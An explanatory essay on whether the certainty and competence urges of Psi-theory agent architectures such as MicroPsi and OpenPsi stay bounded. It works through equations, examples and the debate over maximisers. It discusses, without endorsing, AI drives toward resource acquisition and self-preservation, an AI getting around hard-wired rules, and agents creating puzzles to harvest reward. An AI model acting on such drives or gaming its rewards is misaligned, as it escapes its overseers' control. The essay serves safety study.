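# Do the certainty and competence urges of Psi-style AI architectures stay bounded?

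## Agents driven by needs, and what "bounded" could mean

Psi theory is a psychological theory of motivation, thinking and action that Dietrich Dörner and his group developed at the University of Bamberg in Germany. It treats the mind as a control system that has a small, fixed set of needs, such as food, certainty and the company of others, and acts almost entirely to keep those needs close to their target levels. Since the early 2000s, AI researchers have built software agents based on the theory. The best known are MicroPsi, by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, and OpenPsi, part of Ben Goertzel's open-source AI project OpenCog.

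Most of these needs are easy to imagine satisfied. The need for fuel, for example, is met when the tank is full. This is harder to imagine for the needs for certainty (knowing what things are and what will happen next) and competence (being able to meet one's needs and get past obstacles). They make an agent explore and practise, and a rich world may always hold more facts and skills to learn. The question is whether the agent can ever satisfy these two needs, or whether they bring back the unlimited appetite that a design with fixed targets seems to rule out.

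### From Psi theory to OpenPsi

Dörner set out the Psi theory in two German books, published in 1999 and 2002. An English article, *PSI* (2013), presents it as a computational architecture with five basic human needs. Dörner had framed the theory within psychology, and by the MicroPsi Project's own account it had little effect on people who build agents. Bach wanted a more abstract and formal version that they could use. The project's *Publications regarding the project* lists a first paper on his MicroPsi agent architecture in 2003, the book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* in 2009 and a second generation of the software in 2012.

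In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller (2011) report that MicroPsi at first looked incompatible with OpenCog, but that long conversations with Bach changed their minds. They took MicroPsi's needs and its account of emotion, kept OpenCog's own machinery for memory and reasoning, and used the resulting system, OpenPsi, to run a virtual dog in a game world. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) adapts OpenPsi to agents that talk, and these agents still regulate competence and the reduction of uncertainty, among other things.

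The terms vary a little from paper to paper. A need (OpenPsi calls it a demand) is an internal variable with a target value or range. An urge is the signal that a need has moved away from its target, and it grows with the distance. A goal is a situation that the agent has learnt to associate with satisfying an urge. In *A Motivational System for Cognitive AI* (Bach, 2011), the designer specifies the needs, and the goals come from the environment. For example, nutrition is a need, hunger is the urge, and a bush with berries on it becomes a goal only after the agent has eaten from it.

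Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, compare each need to a leaky storage tank with a current level and a set level. The tank loses a little at every time step, satisfying events add to it, and bad experiences drain it.

A small robot on an island might have three such tanks, for fuel, certainty and company, each starting full at 100. Fuel drops by one unit a minute and the other two by half a unit. After forty minutes fuel is at 60 and the others are at 80, so the fuel urge is the strongest. The robot remembers a depot behind the hill where it filled up yesterday, and reaching the depot becomes its goal. On the way it comes across a machine it has never seen. This lowers certainty to 40, and the strongest urge is now to find out what the machine is. The robot stops, prods it and learns that it is a harmless pump. Certainty rises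 again, the fuel urge is once more the strongest, and the robot continues to the depot. Another robot greets it there, which tops up the company tank.

Bach's design has some refinements that the island leaves out. The agent multiplies the strength of each urge by the estimated chance of satisfying it, so a strong urge that it doesn't know how to satisfy can lose to a weaker one. It also gives a bonus to whatever it is already doing, since otherwise it might switch back and forth between two tanks at nearly the same level. An agent on its way to fuel may also stop for water if it comes across some.

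### Regulators and maximisers

Bach describes all this activity as an attempt to maintain a "dynamic homeostasis". In physiology, homeostasis means keeping a variable, such as body temperature, near a target by correcting deviations in either direction. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback, applied the idea to machines. Within that field, W. Ross Ashby described systems that keep a few "essential variables" within limits. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies Ashby's scheme to agents built on today's large AI models, replacing bodily quantities with task objectives.

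A regulator is a device that acts only to bring a quantity back to its target, whereas a maximiser always prefers more of its quantity. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the agent of economics and game theory as one that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and then chooses the action that maximises expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is.

Need-based agents can have a utility function, and what makes them different is its shape. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) writes homeostatic regulation as a utility problem. The agent maximises minus the distance between the stable state and its total stock, which is what it started with plus what it collects. If a heater's score is minus the distance between the room's temperature and 20 degrees, warming the room from 19 to 20 gains a point and warming it from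 20 to 21 loses one. If a factory's score is the number of paperclips it makes, the millionth paperclip adds as much to the score as the first.

If the heater's score counts a surplus against the agent as much as a shortage, a well-fed agent has a reason to make itself hungrier, which no animal does. *Optimizing Return Distributions* therefore allows for a version that counts only shortages. The leaky tank also ignores surpluses, whereas a demand in OpenPsi has a target range and could fall below or rise above it.

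Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, has its own form of the idea. In the definition that *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses, the reward at each step is

r(t+1) = β · (D(t) − D(t+1)),

where D is the gap between the agent's internal state and its set point and β is a constant. The agent earns something for closing the gap and pays for widening it. Add up the rewards over any stretch of time and everything cancels except the gap at the start minus the gap at the end. An agent of this kind cannot profit by starving itself in order to enjoy a meal, and if it discounts later rewards it comes out slightly behind. Whether the same holds for an agent that creates puzzles in order to solve them depends on how the designer has defined the reward for certainty.

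OpenPsi has a regulator for novelty. If the surroundings provide enough novelty, the importance of the novelty goal falls to zero and the system does not look for more. If the surroundings become monotonous, the importance rises again. Designers can also combine a regulator and a maximiser in one agent. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a penalty for leaving preferred internal ranges, with internal uncertainty as one of the variables, and weighs that penalty against ordinary task objectives. How such an agent behaves will depend on the weight given to the penalty.

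### Why some researchers wanted an alternative

Need-based designs appealed to researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who wanted machines with the breadth of a human mind when most of the field did not. These researchers started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*. Bach complained that work on general intelligence offered a great deal on representation and problem solving but too little on where an agent's goals come from. He also rejected the proposal to define intelligence by the ability to collect reward, because intelligence "is not necessarily reward-seeking". Cai and colleagues gave a more practical reason, which, like Bach's arguments, did not concern safety. They found it easier to make characters with realistic moods and motives with needs than with OpenCog's earlier system of rules.

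The safety argument developed in a neighbouring field, in response to a fear about maximisers. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It never has enough paperclips, so it treats everything in the world, including people, as raw material or an obstacle. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, from the side that took this fear most seriously, assumed that an advanced AI would have a goal system "realized by a utility function". If that assumption is wrong, and a mind can run on a handful of needs that it fills and then leaves alone, such a mind would lack the endless demand that makes the paperclip maker dangerous.

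Several people in or near the AGI community attacked the assumption, though not all of them drew on Psi. *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (Waser, 2010) proposed a motivational system modelled on humans and "lesser creatures", but with a single unchanging goal at the top. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argued that the frightening scenarios belong to one class of design, a logical reasoner with an explicit expected utility function. Loosemore said that no working system of that class existed at human level, while about seven billion human minds were of the kind he preferred, in which many weak constraints jointly determine a decision.

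Goertzel debated this directly with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI safety. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses a machine that sets out to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel felt this goal was stupid, and Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel doubted that a superhuman mind would be "usefully describable as optimizing anything". Muehlhauser held that a superhuman system would get around any hard-wired rule that kept it from its goals.

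Muehlhauser's reply is a good argument against rules, but needs in Psi theory are the source of an agent's goals, not rules that get in their way, so the agent has no obvious motive to get around them. The reply leaves open how far a clever agent would go to keep its needs satisfied. Goertzel admitted that his confidence in OpenCog was based more on intuition than argument. Loosemore's example of seven billion humans is also awkward evidence, because although humans do not maximise paperclips, some have conquered continents.

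Later work makes other arguments against the pure maximiser. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the paperclip machine as one example of a system that fails to balance several objectives. Every animal does this balancing routinely, but engineers usually attempt it by adding terms to one objective and adjusting their weights, and one term tends to swamp the rest. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a strict utility function would also make a system less intelligent, because it would exclude lines of thought that don't bear directly on the score and leave far too many sequences of steps to evaluate. These are reasons to give a system several needs instead of one number, but they don't establish that each need is bounded.

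### Two meanings of "drive"

The word "drive" causes trouble here, because different writers use it for different things. For Bach a drive is something the designer builds in, one of a finite set, each tied to a need. An engineer could print the list and cross one out. (Homeostatic reinforcement learning uses the word for the gap D, which is close to what Psi theory calls an urge.)

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" in any sufficiently advanced AI. These tendencies follow from having almost any goal, without anyone specifying them, because some things, such as resources, help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this instrumental convergence.

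The same behaviour can come from either source. Without its certainty tank, the island robot would still explore somewhat, because a robot that knows where the depots are runs dry less often. So even if the built-in need for certainty can be fully satisfied, the agent may have other reasons to keep exploring.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

The word "bounded" is too vague to settle much, as hunger shows. Past a certain point, missing another meal does not make a person any hungrier. Yet hunger returns every day for life, and it does not determine how a person gets food. Someone could satisfy it by growing vegetables or by ruling an empire that ships in grain from its provinces.

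A bounded signal means the urge has a ceiling. Bounded activity means the agent comes to rest. A bounded footprint means its use of the world's resources stays limited. An agent can be bounded in any one of these senses without being bounded in the others. A gardener who digs the same plot every day for fifty years never finishes, but uses no more land at the end than at the start. An emperor may spend most evenings full and idle while his empire keeps taking more land.

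In the tank model, the urge signal has a ceiling because it can rise no further once the tank is empty. Lasting rest is much harder to get, because the tanks leak, and the size of the leak determines how soon the agent acts again. Volkmer and Alsabah remark that agents with a large leak in the competence tank will be adventurers who look for challenges for the sake of overcoming them. Their agents also keep exploring when no new tiles are left, picking old ones to revisit and preferring places they associate with low certainty. Neither the tank's level nor its leak limits the agent's footprint, meaning what it may do to the world to fill the tank.

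The papers on MicroPsi and OpenPsi refer to homeostasis or target ranges without separating these claims. Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument about which of them hold for certainty and competence, so we have to infer much of the answer from the published equations.

One possible answer is that the urges stay bounded, because certainty and competence work like the fuel tank, and a full tank gives the agent no reason to act. The opposite answer is that they reopen unlimited exploration. Its main premise comes from Bach, who writes that an agent that has learnt to expect a reward from clearing up uncertainty "can actively look for new uncertainties to explore", which he calls diversive exploration.

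Another view, closest to Goertzel's recent work, is that open-ended growth is desirable and a designer can keep it within limits. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* builds on MetaMo, a formal framework that deliberately sets a pull towards self-preservation and continuity ("individuation") against a pull towards exploration and change ("transcendence"). A mathematical condition on how the agent's motives change from one cycle to the next is supposed to provide the limits, by keeping small disturbances from growing into large changes of behaviour.

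## How the certainty and competence urges work

In MicroPsi, Bach modeled the need for certainty on physical needs such as the need for fuel. The agent reacts to uncertainty as it would to pain and tries to get rid of it, usually by exploring. Moving around uses up fuel and eating restores it, whereas certainty rises and falls with how well the agent understands its surroundings and predicts what will happen next.

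### What raises and lowers certainty

Bach's 2011 paper lists six things that lower certainty. The agent may meet an object or event it doesn't know, or recognise an object without knowing what to do with it. It may be unable to make out the scene at all. Something may turn out differently from what it expected. The situation may change faster than it can perceive. Or the agent may be unable to predict far ahead, because the chain of events it expects is very short or splits into too many branches.

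Four things raise certainty: identifying an object or scene completely, working out how everything in it fits into the agent's own behaviour, seeing an expectation come true, and foreseeing a long chain of events with no branches. The island robot gained certainty in the first way when it identified the strange machine as a pump. If it now pulls the handle, expecting water, and water comes out, it gains more because its expectation came true.

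A correct expectation raises certainty even when the predicted event is unpleasant. *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), by Dörner, Schaub and Detje, gives the example of someone who watches storm clouds gather and then gets soaked, as they predicted. Its other examples are a stone that makes rings when it falls into water and a pigeon that pounces on a dropped piece of bread. Events like these are very common, so an agent in a familiar place can keep its certainty high by predicting them correctly, without learning anything new.

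The list of events supports only the claim that the agent explores when its predictions fail or when it encounters something it doesn't know. The certainty urge is therefore a weaker push towards novelty than "novelty seeking" suggests, the term Bach (2016) uses for the reduction of uncertainty in *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, a set of course slides. If an agent looks for novelty in a familiar place, something other than the certainty urge must be causing it.

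Bach also weights each uncertainty signal by how much its object matters to the agent's other needs. An unfamiliar pebble hardly counts, while an unfamiliar noise beside the only water hole counts a lot. Without this weighting, a world rich in detail would keep the certainty tank permanently empty, because almost everything is unfamiliar if examined closely enough. The weights can change as the agent learns which things matter. If the robot discovers that some pebbles contain fuel, every unexamined pebble counts a little more.

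In Dörner's version, uncertainty also causes something like a fright. If certainty stands at 0.9 and an uncertainty signal of strength 0.1 arrives, the level first drops to 0.7 and then recovers to 0.8. The brief extra drop is usually enough to make the agent abandon what it was doing and look around.

Exploring is only one way to regain certainty. As Dörner and colleagues describe it, an agent whose certainty falls tends to investigate if its competence is high and to run away if its competence is low. When it runs away, it retreats to places where it knows what happens or stops looking at whatever confused it. In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* (2012), Bach makes a similar exception for agents that have little skill at exploring. Avoidance can satisfy the certainty urge as well as exploration can, so the urge could lead to either, depending largely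 on the agent's competence.

### Specific and general competence

Specific competence is the agent's estimate of its chance of satisfying a particular urge with a behaviour it already knows. If the robot has reached the depot on nine of its last ten attempts, its specific competence for finding fuel there might be 0.9. General competence is the agent's estimate of how well it will do when it has no such record, and Bach compares it to self-confidence.

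In the 2011 paper, only general competence is a need with its own urge. In the 2012 paper, success at a particular task also brings a reward and failure a penalty, so acquiring a skill can become a goal in itself. The 2016 slides add a third kind of competence, "effect oriented", without explaining it.

Dörner's account suggests what this third kind might be. In his theory, having an effect on the world raises competence, and one of his examples is destroying a telephone box. Someone who feels helpless may throw a teacup at the wall to have some effect, or, more constructively, write a poem or a computer program. Satisfying any need, for example by eating a slice of cake, also raises competence, and any need that stays unsatisfied lowers it. The competence tank therefore reflects how well the agent is doing at everything else, including its dealings with others (Bach leaves out a separate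 need for social power because he regards it as competence at satisfying social needs).

Bach computes general competence as a floating average over the agent's pleasure signals and its inverted displeasure signals. In a simple version, the new level might be nine tenths of the old level plus one tenth of the latest result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If an agent starts at 0.5 and succeeds ten times in a row, its level rises to 0.83. Ten more successes raise the level only to 0.94, and no number of successes will take it past 1. If the agent then fails ten times, its level falls to 0.33.

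This average has a maximum, and old successes soon stop contributing to it. The agent therefore can't build up competence for later, and has to keep succeeding, or at least avoid failing, to keep it high. If competence were a total count of successes instead, the agent would always have a reason to want another one.

### How the urges compete

When several urges are active, Bach's rule for the strength of each motive is

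motive strength = urge × (general competence + specific competence).

Suppose that the robot's fuel urge is 0.4 and its certainty urge is 0.6, because it has just seen the strange machine. Its specific competence is 0.4 for reaching the depot and zero for understanding the machine. If its general competence is 0.5, the fuel motive has a strength of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the certainty motive 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so it walks past the machine. If its general competence is 0.9, the figures are 0.52 and 0.54, and it stops to investigate. The needs are identical in the two cases. The second robot explores because it is more confident, and confidence counts for most in tasks that the agent knows nothing about. (The two competences can add up to more than 1, so their sum is really a score and not a probability.)

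Two adjustments can change the result. The first is the selection threshold, a bonus added to the motive the agent is already acting on. With a bonus of 0.05, the confident robot's fuel motive rises to 0.57 and the robot keeps walking. Bach lets the size of the bonus vary with circumstances, so the same agent can be "opportunistic" at one time and "stubborn" at another.

The other adjustment is for deadlines, which the agent handles by adding an urgency term to the urge before multiplying. Bach suggests estimating urgency as the time needed divided by the time left. If the depot is ten minutes away and closes in twenty, the agent adds 0.5 to its urge for fuel, which is more than the original urge. A busy agent will often postpone curiosity, because it seldom has a deadline unless the thing to investigate is about to disappear.

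The rule has an odd consequence for the competence urge, though Bach doesn't mention it. General competence affects that urge twice: a low level makes the urge stronger, but it also makes the agent less hopeful of satisfying it. Suppose that general competence g runs from 0 to 1, that its target is 1, and that the agent has no specific skill to fall back on. The urge is then 1 − g, and the strength of the motive is

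g × (1 − g).

This comes to 0.09 when g is 0.9, rises to 0.25 when g is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when g is 0.1. Agents between the extremes are the most likely to set themselves a challenge, because a very successful agent has little need to demonstrate its competence and a thoroughly defeated one hardly expects to succeed. Dörner and colleagues describe much the same pattern in their simulations, where low competence leads the agent to seek adventure as long as competence isn't too low.

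### Why the agent prefers problems of medium difficulty

Bach expects the agent to seek problems that will raise its competence and to avoid those that are too demanding, because failing at them would frustrate the competence urge. Ideally, he writes, the agent ends up in an environment of medium difficulty.

The agent has little to gain from an endless series of easy successes, just as it has little to gain from very hard problems. One reason is that reducing uncertainty is a main source of competence in Bach's design, and a task the agent has done a hundred times has no uncertainty left to reduce. Another is that in Dörner's theory, the gain in competence depends on how large a need the agent has just satisfied. An agent with an efficient routine eats before it gets very hungry, so each meal adds little to its competence.

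Psychologists have a similar idea about people, called optimal challenge. It is part of Self-Determination Theory, an account of human motivation in which competence is one of the basic needs. *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling* (Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2025) uses competence and optimal challenge as a test case for turning the theory into computer models.

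In Bach's account, "medium" difficulty is relative to the agent's current abilities. Opening a door may be a suitable challenge for a robot that has just learnt to use its arm, but a month later it will be trivial, and the robot will need a harder task, such as opening a lock. The competence tank stays the same size, but the agent needs harder problems to fill it. If the world has none, the agent will get only smaller gains.

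### Looking for new uncertainties

The exploration described so far begins when something puzzles the agent. Dörner and colleagues call this specific exploration, a term they take from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. In diversive exploration, the agent goes looking for puzzles that it could have left alone.

Bach expects this because the agent "may anticipate the reward signals from successful uncertainty reduction". This anticipation comes from ordinary learning. When the robot finds out what the pump is, its certainty urge falls, which produces a pleasure signal proportional to the fall. The signal strengthens the link in memory between the urge and what the robot has just done. After enough such experiences, the robot expects pleasure from investigating things, just as it expects pleasure from the depot. It can then look for something to investigate. Bach says competence works the same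 way, because the agent learns to anticipate the reward for overcoming obstacles and so goes looking for them.

It isn't clear whether an agent would still seek new uncertainties when its certainty tank is full. By Bach's rule, the strength of a motive is the urge multiplied by competence. A full tank makes the urge zero, so exploration can't win out over other motives, however much pleasure the agent expects from it. Bach also writes that all goal-directed actions start from a motive connected to an urge. On a strict reading, an agent looks for new uncertainties only when its certainty is at least slightly below target, or when the search helps meet some other need. The word "anticipate" suggests a looser reading, in which the expected reward is enough by itself. The agent's behavior depends largely on which reading a programmer implements, and the 2011 paper deliberately leaves implementation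 open.

Dörner and colleagues get diversive exploration in a different way. Their agent, Ψ, is a simulated steam engine on an island that needs water and fuel. In a simplified version of this world, it begins by trying things at random, often hurts itself, and nearly dies of thirst in the first hundred time steps. It then remembers enough to make plans, and eventually settles into a routine of shuttling between a place with fuel and a place with water.

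Ψ is safe and well fed there, and its certainty is high, but its competence slowly sinks. The level drops a little by itself, and the small, regular satisfactions of the routine aren't enough to restore it. After a while Ψ declares, in phrases its programmers wrote, that it is bored. It then tries a different direction from usual and soon gets hurt. According to the paper, such wandering can be useful because an agent that has explored the neighbourhood will know of another water source if the usual one dries up.

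Dörner's agent explores because its competence is low, whereas Bach's may explore because it expects a reward. Once its competence returns to the target level, Dörner's agent has no further reason to explore until routine lowers its competence again. An agent that explores for expected reward has no such stopping point unless the size of the reward depends on how much certainty the agent lacks.

Ψ also keeps exploring because it forgets. Each link in its memory has a strength between 0 and 1, and weak links fade fastest. With the published example settings, a link of strength 0.9 falls to 0.889 in one time step, while a link of strength 0.2 falls to 0.141. Ψ remembers the paths it uses every day, but parts of the island it hasn't visited for a long time become unknown again. An agent with this kind of memory will always have something to find out, even on a small island that never changes.

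### The later equations

Later versions of MicroPsi give exact formulas for much of this. Each need has a value v between 0 (empty) and 1 (fully satisfied), and a weight ω, which is a positive number that determines how much the need counts against the others. The strength of the urge is

urge = ω × (1 − v)².

The published formula limits the shortfall, 1 − v, to between 0 and 1, where v is the need's current level. The exponent 2 is printed on the upper limit, where it has no effect because 1 squared is 1, so the sensible reading is that it squares the whole shortfall. Squaring keeps the urge weak when the shortfall is small and makes it strong when the shortfall is large. With a weight of 1, the urge is 0.01 when v is 0.9, 0.25 when v is 0.5, and 0.81 when v is 0.1.

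The ceiling on the urge is therefore ω, but not every version of the theory has a ceiling. In Dörner's version, the signal also depends on how long the shortage has lasted. Ψ adds up the shortfalls over time and takes the logarithm of the sum, so the signal grows quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The authors say this keeps its growth within limits, and in practice it does. But a logarithm has no maximum, so the urge would keep rising for as long as the need stayed unsatisfied.

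Three more numbers describe how a need changes. Gain determines how much a satisfying event raises v, loss determines how much a frustrating event lowers it, and decay is the rate at which v falls when nothing happens. A rise in v produces pleasure proportional to the size of the rise multiplied by the gain and the agent's sensitivity to pleasure. A fall in v produces pain, and a very low v, for example below 0.1, can cause continuous pain.

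Pleasure therefore depends on the change in the tank and not on how badly the agent needed it. Raising certainty from 0.2 to 0.4 gives exactly as much pleasure as raising it from 0.8 to 1, but with a weight of 1, the urge falls by 0.28 in the first case and by only 0.04 in the second. This difference didn't arise in the 2011 design, because pleasure was proportional to the fall in the urge, and the urge was proportional to the shortage. Now that the shortage is squared, the last fifth of the tank has little effect on what the agent decides to do next, but the agent learns as much from filling it as from filling any other fifth. An agent whose certainty is usually high could therefore acquire a strong habit of exploring, even though it seldom has much need to.

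The target also changed. In the 2012 paper, the urge depends on the absolute difference between the current level and the target. If the target for certainty were below the maximum, an agent would have an urge to seek uncertainty when its environment became too predictable. The later formula rules this out by setting the target at the maximum, but OpenPsi's target ranges still allow it.

Anticipation has its own formula. When the agent thinks about a future event, it gets part of the expected change in advance. For a pleasant event, that part is

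c × s × r / (1 + d × t),

where c is how sure the agent is that the event will happen, s is its skill at taking advantage of it, r is the reward, t is the time until then and d is the rate at which it discounts the future. Take a puzzle that would restore 0.2 of certainty. The agent is 90 per cent sure of finding the puzzle, has a skill of 0.5, expects to need ten steps to reach it, and discounts at 0.1 per step. Thinking about the puzzle is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.045. This puts a number on the anticipation that Bach described in 2011. The formula works in the other direction too: the prospect of future uncertainty can lower certainty now, and the less skilled the agent is, the more an unpleasant prospect hurts.

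### How often the agent has to act

Suppose that the certainty tank leaks at a constant rate of 0.01 per time step (a simplification) and that each certainty event restores 0.2. The agent then needs one event every 20 steps to offset the leak, for as long as it runs. If the leak doubles, it needs one every 10 steps. In general, the number of events needed per step is the leak per step divided by the amount each event restores.

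The urge is bounded and can stay very weak, but the activity it drives doesn't end. If the agent acts whenever certainty has dropped to 0.8, an urge with a weight of 1 never rises above 0.04, which is 4 per cent of its maximum. Over a million steps, the agent will still need 50,000 certainty events.

A real agent would need far fewer events to keep its certainty nearly full than to keep it partly full, because the later equations suggest that needs decay along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. If the whole decline takes 100 steps, certainty takes about 38 steps to fall from 1.0 to 0.8 but only about 8 to fall from 0.8 to 0.6. An agent that restores its certainty to 1.0 every time it reaches 0.8 would need about 26 events per 1,000 steps, while one that lets it move between 0.6 and 0.8 would need about 120.

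These figures are the minimum needed to make up for the leak. The agent must also make up for the certainty it loses whenever it meets an unknown object or an expectation fails. The events needn't be discoveries, because correct predictions also count. The 50 events could be 50 sunrises that the agent foresaw, so in a familiar place it can offset the leak without learning anything.

The designer could also leave out the decay. In the later model, most needs decay by themselves, but not necessarily all of them. In Dörner's simulation, competence falls without any outside cause, while certainty rises and falls with the signals the agent receives. If certainty did not decay, an agent in a perfectly predictable place could satisfy that need once and it would stay satisfied. Competence would also have to stop decaying before the agent could rest.

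### Settings for different personalities

Bach used these numbers in 2012 to model human personality. Psychologists often describe people by five broad traits, including openness to new experiences and neuroticism, a tendency to be anxious and emotionally unstable. Bach's idea was that one architecture could produce all of them if the designer changed the weight, gain, loss and decay of a few needs. He gives no figures, only high and low. For certainty and competence, his settings include these:

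| Personality | Decay | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | High | High | – |
| Neurotic | High | – | High |
| Emotionally stable | Very low | – | Very low |
| Conscientious | Sometimes high for competence, low for certainty | Low | High |

Certainty and competence leak away equally fast in the open and neurotic agents, so both have to replenish them constantly. The open agent gets a large reward when it succeeds, which Bach expects to make it curious, while the neurotic agent gets a large penalty when it fails, which he expects to make it anxious. The stable agent needs fewer successes and failure affects it little, so he expects it to be rather complacent. The stable agent's setting is the obvious choice for anyone who wants an agent that explores only a little.

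High gain is harder to interpret. If an event restores 0.4 instead of 0.2, the agent in the 20-step example needs an event only every 40 steps. If the agent responds only to the shortage, high gain should therefore make it explore less, because each discovery satisfies it for longer. Bach predicts the opposite, a strong tendency to look for new situations, because the discoveries are so rewarding. His prediction makes sense only if the reward also attracts the agent. The high decay in his recipe hides the need for this attraction, since it would make the agent explore often anyway. The 2016 slides describe openness by strong gain and good exploring skills, without mentioning decay, so in that version the tendency to explore has to come mostly from the attraction of the reward.

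Gain and loss also determine whether an agent benefits from creating a puzzle in order to solve it. Suppose an agent with a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5 starts with its certainty tank full. It deliberately confuses itself with a puzzle of size 0.2, which lowers certainty by 0.1. Solving the puzzle brings certainty back to 1 and produces 0.1 of pleasure. If pain depends on loss in the way that pleasure depends on gain, and the agent is equally sensitive to both, the earlier fall produced only 0.05 of pain. The agent then ends with a full tank and a net pleasure of 0.05, and it can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

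With the numbers reversed, a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 1, the same puzzle produces 0.2 in pain and only 0.05 in pleasure. It also leaves certainty at 0.9. These settings roughly match Bach's conscientious agent, which would do better to avoid puzzles.

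## The case that the urges stay bounded

The simplest reason to think curiosity has a limit in these designs is that an OpenPsi agent stops looking for novelty once it has enough. Other needs also compete with curiosity, since an agent that is busy finding fuel can't explore. The most exact argument comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have proved that, under a certain kind of reward, an agent can't gain by creating a need just to satisfy it. The proof depends on how the designer sets the rewards, and MicroPsi allows settings under which it doesn't hold.

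### How OpenPsi turns novelty-seeking off

Cai and colleagues give each goal a "short-term importance" that works like money. The top-level goals receive it and spend it on proposing procedures for the agent to run or on funding subgoals. When a demand is inside its target range, the matching goal receives none, so it can't do either. The goal's long-term importance stays at its maximum so that the system never deletes the goal.

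Suppose an OpenPsi agent plays with blocks and its target range for novelty is 0.4 to 0.7. A visitor brings a bag of toys, novelty rises to 0.6, and the agent has no reason to look for more. After the visitor leaves, the agent builds everything it can think of with the old blocks, and novelty sinks to 0.3. The novelty goal receives importance again, and the agent starts looking for something new. If five visitors arrive at once and novelty reaches 0.9, the agent should try to get away from them, because an urge in OpenPsi pushes a demand back into its range from either side. A reward for every new thing the agent sees would have no such upper limit.

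The general rule gives a satisfied goal zero importance, but in Cai and colleagues' novelty example the importance is only "low". A goal with a little money could still fund some exploring when the agent has no other goal to work on.

Other goals can also lead the agent to seek novelty. In one example, the agent wants rewards from its teachers and has learnt that they like surprising buildings, so it adopts the subgoal "create surprising new structures", which it will pursue even when its own need for novelty is met. Reward from teachers is also a demand with a target range, so this exploration should stop too once the teachers have praised the agent enough. However, exploration stays bounded only if every goal that drives it is bounded, and OpenCog also has "spontaneous" activity, in which importance spreads through the agent's memory and can trigger actions without any goal.

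### Interruptions by other needs

In Bach's design, only one motive at a time controls what the agent does. If finding fuel, making repairs and keeping company take up 60 minutes of every 100, the agent has 40 minutes left for exploring. A strong certainty urge can take more than that for a while, but the fuel tank keeps emptying in the meantime, and eventually the fuel urge wins. (This assumes that the designer has given fuel enough weight. If the ceiling on the fuel urge is far below the ceiling on the certainty urge, the robot could explore until it stops moving.)

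Hunger can also make exploring less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine all of an animal's shortages into a single number, the drive, and define reward as a fall in the drive. With two needs, the drive is

D = (a^n + b^n)^(1/m),

where a and b are the distances of the two needs from their targets and n and m are constants, with n greater than m and m greater than 1.

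For example, if n is 4, m is 2 and the agent is short of certainty by 0.2, clearing up the uncertainty when it isn't hungry lowers the drive from 0.04 to 0. If the agent is also short of fuel by 0.6, clearing up the same uncertainty lowers the drive from 0.3622 to 0.36, so the reward is 0.0022, about a twentieth as large. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments with the same pattern, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

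A designer can leave this effect out. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gives an agent three needs, including a need to explore, and adds up their squares. The reward for exploring is then the same whether or not the other needs are met, though those needs can still compete with exploration for the agent's time.

Competition limits exploration less as the agent's life gets easier. If the robot gets good enough at its chores to finish them in 20 minutes instead of 60, it has 80 minutes free. Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, found something similar in simulated robots that needed energy and also got pleasure from certain places. Pleasure affected behaviour most in the robots that used energy slowly, and robots in danger of running out ignored it. An able agent in a world with plenty of resources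 would be like the robots that used energy slowly, so competition alone is a poor limit on its curiosity.

Other needs can cause exploration. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out that an agent that has found water must keep using that water while searching for food.

### Why a loop earns nothing

If the drive at successive moments is D0, D1, D2 and so on, the rewards over n steps add up to

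(D0 − D1) + (D1 − D2) + … + (Dn−1 − Dn) = D0 − Dn.

An agent that ends where it started has therefore earned nothing.

Suppose the island robot understands its pump perfectly, then scrambles the parts until it no longer knows which pipe goes where. Its certainty falls by 0.2. For simplicity, let the drive equal the shortage of certainty. The robot is then penalized 0.2 for scrambling the parts and rewarded 0.2 when it works out the arrangement again and its certainty returns to full. However many times it repeats this cycle, the total is zero. The total would also be zero if the drive were the square of the shortage, or any other function of the robot's current state.

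However, nothing in the reward discourages the robot from scrambling its pump, since it neither gains nor loses by doing so. Keramati and Gutkin explain why with a walk in the hills, where height represents drive, so going down is rewarding and going up is punishing. Every route between the same two points has the same total reward, even one over a dangerous peak.

Discounting, which means counting later rewards for less than earlier ones, supplies the discouragement. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by d, where d is slightly less than 1, the total for a path that ends at the target is

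D0 − (1 − d) × (D1 + d·D2 + d²·D3 + …).

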